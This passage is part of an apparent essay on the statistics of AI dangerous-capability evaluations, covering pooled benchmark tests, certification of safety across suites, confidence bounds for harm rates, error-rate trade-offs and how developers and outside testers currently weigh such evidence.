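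The discriminant evidence was much weaker. General ability had a correlation of 0.60 with success on ordinary retail tasks. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for general ability, none of the three widely completed safety benchmarks had a detectable association with that success. This result is consistent with the benchmarks measuring something other than competence, but the study was too small to show that they do. With 18 models, it had 80% power only for correlations of about 0.62 or more. For a correlation of 0.4, its power was about 35%, and reaching 80% would take about 47 models. Wang and colleagues say that the null result does not establish discriminant validity.

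Small samples can also create spurious patterns. R-Judge and AgentHarm scores seemed to be negatively correlated across the first seven models (−0.64), but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

A benchmark's correlation with general ability also depends on its scoring rule. R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU. The share of safe records that models correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16, though both figures come from the same answers. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well by being incompetent. These benchmarks mostly test behavior, while hazard suites test ability, but a developer seeking discriminant evidence for hazard suites would face the same shortage of models.

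### Subtracting general ability

A developer can still ask whether a particular gain is larger than general ability predicts. In the running example, the eight suites show an average gain of 10 points, with a standard error of 3.5. Suppose benchmarks unrelated to the hazard show that general ability rose by 0.28, about half a year of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured for the best models. If the hazard suites' curve has a slope parameter of 1 and the earlier model scored 50%, the newer model's predicted score is 57%, a gain of 7 points. Assume this predicted gain has a standard error of 2 points.

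| Quantity | Points | Standard error | z | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled gain on the hazard suites | 10 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.0023 |
| Gain predicted from general ability | 7 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.0002 |
| Excess | 3 | 4.0 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The standard error of the excess is √(3.5² + 2²) = 4.0 if the two errors are independent. Statisticians call this kind of comparison a *contrast*. It is also a one-degree-of-freedom test, with positive weights on the hazard suites and negative weights on the general ones.

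The pooled gain is significant and the hazard-specific excess is not, but this does not show that general ability explains the whole gain. The 95% interval for the excess runs from −5 to 11 points. The test has 80% power only if the true excess is at least 10 points, as large as the entire measured gain. Adding items to the hazard suites would lower that threshold, but only to 5 points even with unlimited items, because the uncertainty in the prediction would remain.

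The prediction's standard error must include the usual scatter of individual models around the curve, as a prediction interval does. The general benchmarks must also exclude the hazard suites, or the analyst will subtract part of the hazardous gain from itself. For example, CAISI's overall scale for DeepSeek V4 includes cyber benchmarks, so comparing it with a cyber scale would understate any difference. But subtraction can remove some of the shared bias that pooling does not. If weak prompts lowered the new model's scores on both the hazard suites and the general benchmarks, much of the error would cancel.

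The excess can help show why scores rose. A large excess could be due to specialized training data, leaked questions or better elicitation on the hazard suites. If there is little or no excess, the developer should expect the next general improvement to bring a similar rise in hazardous skill.

A safety threshold usually concerns what the model enables someone to do, whether through hazard-specific skill or general ability. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's commitment to track whether models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic's to identify whether they "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. If a model's general reasoning gets a novice past a difficult step, that is still assistance. A policy based only on the excess over general ability would not flag a model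 whose hazardous skill grew in step with its general ability, which is the pattern Ren and colleagues found for WMDP. The total gain is the better statistic for a threshold, provided that higher scores mean more help for an attacker, which they may not if the new model is only better at formatting its answers.

### Whether suite scores predict real assistance

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring that help directly, as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. They recommend testing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Most capability suites test only the AI alone. A model can answer correctly without helping a novice much, because the novice may not know what to ask or may fail at the manual work. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the leading models of mid-2025 produced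 no significant gain in the main outcome.

Trials cannot ethically use harmful tasks, so researchers have to use safer substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest accepting a substitute only if it predicts performance on similar tasks, for example with an R² above 0.25 on new data. This is a lenient threshold, since an R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 and leaves up to three-quarters of the variance unexplained. It also remains untested whether performance on similar harmless tasks predicts performance on the harmful one.

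Because trials take months, they also propose a regression that predicts the benefit to users from benchmark scores:

benefit = β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …

A developer could then estimate the benefit of each new model without running a trial each time, and save trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. But data are scarce. Vaccaro and colleagues found few trials, many with small samples or no control group. With eight suites and an intercept, the regression has nine coefficients, so it needs results for at least nine models to estimate them at all, and many more to estimate them well. If scores on the suites are correlated, the estimates are even less stable.

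A single pooled score would need only one slope. Ho and colleagues found that their ability number explained 85% of the variance in METR's time horizons, on a logarithmic scale, while single benchmarks explained a median of 62%. A time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. This result is encouraging for pooling, but time horizons also come from models working alone, so they are weak evidence of how well people use a model's help. A forecast from general ability would also fail to identify a model that is unusually good at virology, so a hazard score well above what general ability predicts is a good reason to run a new trial.

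## Finding a danger and certifying its absence

Trials take months, and developers usually have to decide sooner whether a new model has become more dangerous. They may want to show that the model has improved overall, that it has crossed a danger threshold on at least one suite, or that it is below the threshold on every suite. These claims have different null hypotheses, so they need different tests.

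| Claim | Null hypothesis | Test for k suites at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Capability has risen on average | The average gain is zero or less | One-degree-of-freedom test |
| At least one suite is above its threshold | Every suite is at or below its threshold | Union–intersection: reject if any p-value is below 5%/k |
| Every suite is below its threshold | At least one suite is at or above its threshold | Intersection–union: reject only if every p-value is below 5% |

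### Any suite above, or every suite below

A *union–intersection test* is used to find danger on any suite, so one clear result above a threshold is enough to reject its null hypothesis. Testing every suite at 5% would cause too many false alarms, so the *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of suites, which means that with eight suites a p-value has to be below 0.00625. Keeping 80% power on a given suite then requires about 80% more items in it than if it were the only suite. The adaptive tests described earlier can have more power when several suites share an effect, but the Bonferroni method shows which suite crossed its threshold.

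An *intersection–union test* starts from the opposite assumption, that the model is dangerous on at least one suite. The model must pass every suite to be certified, but each suite can be tested at the full 5% level. If the model is at the danger threshold on one suite, the developer can certify it only if it passes that suite by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time, even when the suites' errors are correlated.

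This test has low power. Suppose every threshold is a 70% pass rate, and the model's true pass rate is 50% on all eight suites. A 50-item suite shows that the model is below the threshold if the model passes 29 items or fewer, which happens with 90% probability. If the suites are independent, all eight show this only 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time, although the model is 20 points below every threshold. Raising that probability to 90% would take 98.7% power on each suite, or about 87 items per suite instead of 50. Positively correlated errors help, because the scores are then more likely to fall below their cutoffs together.

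A pooled average cannot replace the separate tests. Suppose the model passes 25 of 50 items on each of seven suites and 45 of 50 on the eighth. Its average pass rate is 55%, with a 95% upper bound of 59%, well below 70%. But if the model's true pass rate on the eighth suite were 70%, it would pass 45 or more items only 0.07% of the time. Multiplying by eight for the Bonferroni correction gives p = 0.006, which is strong evidence of danger on that suite.

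Pooling can also make the evidence of safety look stronger than it is. In the running example, the new model passes 30 of 50 items on every suite. The pooled test against a 70% threshold gives a p-value below 0.00001, but each suite's p-value is 0.08, so the developer cannot certify any of them. The average true pass rate is almost certainly below the threshold, but one of the eight suites' true pass rates could still be above it.

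### Margins and confidence bounds

A non-significant pooled gain is even weaker evidence of safety. Suppose the eight suites show an average gain of 3 points with a standard error of 3.5. The one-sided p-value is 0.20, so a developer might report no significant increase. But the 95% upper bound on the gain is 3 + 1.645 × 3.5 = 8.8 points. Smaller suites would raise this bound and make a significant result less likely, so a developer who only had to avoid significance could improve its chances by testing less.

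To show that any gain is small, the developer must first choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest acceptable gain. The null hypothesis is that the true gain is at least this large, and the developer rejects it if the upper bound is below the margin. In the example, the upper bound is below a 10-point margin but not a 5-point one. After a non-significant result, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend two one-sided tests (TOST), which check that the effect is neither too far above zero nor too far below it. For a hazardous capability, only the first of these checks matters.

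Equivalence tests need a lot of data. With a 5-point margin and no true gain, a test on eight suites of 50 items would show equivalence only 41% of the time. Reaching 95% would take about 270 items per suite for each model. Even then, the conclusion would apply only to the average. An average gain of 5 points over eight suites could come from a gain of 40 points on one suite and none on the others.

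The margin also needs a fixed reference, because small gains add up. If a developer allows each model to be up to 5 points better than the last, six releases can add 30 points without any of them exceeding the margin.

### What a clean result rules out

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied similar reasoning to eight widely used safety suites. These suites measure harmful outputs, refusals or safety knowledge rather than dangerous capability, but the calculations are much the same. Kaur assumed that an older model gives a harmful output on 1% of prompts and a newer one on 0.5%, then calculated how often each suite would detect the improvement at the 5% significance level.

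| Suite | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

XSTest had the lowest power of the eight benchmarks and SafetyBench the highest. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,679 prompts for each model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. Because Kaur assumed the same harm rates for every benchmark, their power differs only because they have different numbers of prompts.

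Combining the four suites in the table would raise power to about 76% if the harm rate halved on all of them. But XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice knowledge test, so there is little reason to expect a common effect.

A result with no harmful outputs is easier to interpret. If the true harm rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly 3/n. If none of AdvBench's 520 prompts produces a harmful output, the harm rate is therefore below 0.57% with 95% confidence. The table gives Kaur's figures for rarer harms.

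| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to keep that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

Kaur concludes that existing suites are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare ones. I would add that pooling clean results has the same limit as pooling averages. Eight clean suites of 520 prompts put the average harm rate below 0.07%, but the bound for any single suite is still 0.57%.

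Kaur also compares the evidence from a clean result with the evidence from one harmful output. At a 1% harm rate and 520 prompts, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because both results favor the safer hypothesis. In 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate should produce about five harmful outputs and a model with a 0.5% rate two or three, so a single harmful output is evidence for the lower rate. For a capability threshold, one reproducible success can matter much more, because it shows that the model can do the task.

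All these bounds assume independent prompts that resemble real use. If a suite has 25 prompts per template and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. If attackers use requests unlike those in the suite, a clean result puts no bound on how often they succeed.

A better procedure can provide more evidence than a larger suite. Suppose an expert team would get a harmful result from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. By Kaur's calculation, one failed attempt is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the team would also succeed with 85% of acceptable models, its failure is much weaker evidence that the model is acceptable. To estimate the success rate on dangerous models, testers need a *positive control*, a model they already know has the capability. Kaur finds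 that laboratories often have such models but almost never report the rate.

### Choosing the error rates

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety tests should reverse the usual priorities of behavioral science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power at the 5% level for the smallest effect of safety concern. They also recommend lenient corrections for multiple tests, because strict ones such as Bonferroni can hide real risks, and reporting raw and corrected p-values side by side.

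Reaching 95% power takes about 75% more data than reaching the customary 80%. In the running example, Stouffer's test would need about 67 items per suite instead of 38 to detect a 10-point gain. In trials with people, the required sample size depends far more on the size of the effect to be detected. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect of concern. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the laboratory trial with 153 novices, a one-sided test with 95% power needs about 44 people per group to detect a fivefold rise and about 440 to detect a doubling. A trial designed to detect a fivefold rise can therefore meet the 95% standard and still miss a doubling of the success rate.

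The target of 95% power at the 5% level makes misses and false alarms equally likely, at 5% each, so it doesn't quite reverse the usual priorities. Reversing the customary rates would allow false alarms 20% of the time and misses 5% of the time, and would need no more data than a customary test.

The case for lenient correction is stronger, but it depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Suppose a model is dangerous on one of eight suites, and an uncorrected test on that suite has 80% power. A Bonferroni correction lowers the power to 50%. Without the correction, however, a safe model sets off at least one false alarm 34% of the time, compared with 5% with it.

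Let π be the probability that a new model is dangerous in this way, and L the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Allowing for lucky alarms on the other suites, the uncorrected tests have a lower expected cost when

L > 0.84 × (1 − π)/π.

If one model in ten is dangerous, lenient testing is justified only when a miss is at least eight times as bad as a false alarm, and if one in a hundred is, the ratio must be at least 83. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, which would justify lenient testing in both cases.

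Retesting is usually better than either choice. A developer could test each suite at the 5% level without correction, then retest any flagged suite at the same level with twice as many fresh items. The chance of a false alarm after both stages is about 2%, and the chance of confirming the dangerous suite is 78%. For a safe model, retesting adds only about 10% to the number of items on average, but developers would have to write a reserve of unused items in advance.

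Repeated releases make false alarms more of a problem. Over six releases of equally safe models, uncorrected tests on eight suites produce at least one false alarm 91% of the time. Bonferroni correction reduces this to 26%, and retesting reduces it to 11%. A developer who gets a false alarm from most releases may well start to ignore the alarms.

The advice to be lenient should not extend to certifying safety. In an intersection–union test, the 5% level limits the chance of certifying a model that is dangerous on some suite, so raising it to 10% doubles the allowed risk. Retrying also favors the developer. If a model is at the threshold on one suite and clearly safe on the rest, six independent attempts at the 5% level will certify it at least once about 26% of the time. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts.

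### How developers decide now

In recent public documents, developers weigh their evidence by judgment, with no sign of formal pooling. Anthropic's risk reports give verbal ratings. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes the same problem in the February report, where most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

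A survey has sampling error too. Even if all 16 respondents had given the same answer, up to 17% of similar staff might disagree, by the calculation that gives the bound for clean prompts. They also work at the same company and may share blind spots.

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 also relied heavily on experts. The company concluded that the model could not replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a *novel* weapon. Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that this was likely, but noted that the expert assessments may have involved fewer than ten people, with only three commenting on chemical weapons. They also suspected that a small computing budget had limited the model's performance on an automated RNA design task. Running more suites with the same restrictions would not have corrected any resulting underestimate.

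OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for biological tests of its High threshold, tests of its Critical threshold and tests that are only informational. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life-science research, lists eight biological and chemical suites, from virology troubleshooting to predicting whether coronaviruses can enter cells. Each suite has its own section, and the contents list shows no section for a combined result. For the previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI reported that results on the biological and chemical evaluations met the High threshold but fell below Critical.

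That rating combines two of the claims above. Meeting the High threshold requires evidence that a capability is present, while falling below the Critical threshold requires evidence that a greater capability is absent. The same scores can support the first claim well and the second poorly.

OpenAI has sometimes placed the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. When it released ChatGPT agent, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High capability as a precaution. This is close to the logic of an intersection–union test, in which a model counts as dangerous until the evidence shows otherwise.

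Outsiders trying to pool the published results would often lack the necessary figures. Reed and colleagues found that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included confidence intervals for the Virology Capabilities Test but no human baseline scores. The reports on Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 omitted confidence intervals for the same test.

### SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra

Outside testers also rely on judgment. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) compares OpenAI's latest model with GPT-6 Astra on several biology benchmarks. The newer model did better on some and worse on others.

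| Benchmark | Change from GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | About 3 points higher, at 61% |
| VCT-v2, which is harder to answer by shortcuts | About 3 points higher, at 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Modestly higher |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Lower |
| World-Class Biology | Lower |
| Advanced Screening Evasion | 3 points lower, at 69.8% |

SecureBio describes these as mixed changes, not a distinct step change in biological capability. With three results up and three down, a sign test finds no evidence of an overall gain. Stouffer's test and the summed chi-square need z-scores, and the published summary, which refers readers to a technical report for the full results, does not contain enough to calculate them. An analyst would also need

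- both models' exact scores on every benchmark
- the number of questions each model answered, because the knowledge scores leave out refusals
- standard errors, and what kind of variation they cover
- results for each question, or at least the correlation between the two models
- how far VCT and VCT-v2 overlap.

What the standard errors measure can change the conclusion. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April and reported a VCT score of 52.0% ± 0.3% on 322 questions. It did not define the ±, but the usual standard error for a pass rate on that many questions is 2.8 points, so the 0.3 probably covers only the variation between repeated runs. If both Astra models had a standard error of 0.3 points, a 3-point gain would have a z-score of 7 for a difference in benchmark accuracy. With the usual standard errors and no pairing, the same gain would have a z-score of only 0.8 for a difference in generalized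 accuracy.

Even a complete pooled analysis would not answer the main safety question, because both models score far above the expert baseline of 21.6% on VCT. SecureBio considered its finding about refusals the most consequential. With OpenAI's external biological filters switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests on the screening-evasion benchmark. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. A pooled capability score would not have shown the low refusal rate or its correction.

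### The case for judgment

Evaluators can use judgment to weigh evidence that has no useful z-score. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During the test, the model found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. This is strong evidence of a dangerous skill, and averaging it with scores from other suites would obscure it.

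Many evaluations are also hard to reduce to a number. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed developers' model cards and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For the other evaluations, the cards gave too little information to interpret the results. A formal test that used only the question sets would leave out more than half of Anthropic's evaluations.

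Risk depends on safeguards as well as capability. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's filters that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Such a gap can raise the risk from a model even if its test scores haven't changed.

These are good reasons not to base the decision on a pooled p-value alone, but they don't justify leaving the standard of evidence open. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory test for which the company had not yet set a threshold for concerning results. The same card quotes two pandemic experts who found that GPT-6.2 Astra "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into novel threats. Their view is useful, but without a positive control, readers can't tell how often the same exercise would have detected a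 model that could do this. Developers could run such exercises on models with known abilities and decide beforehand what result would change the rating, and still leave the final decision to experts.
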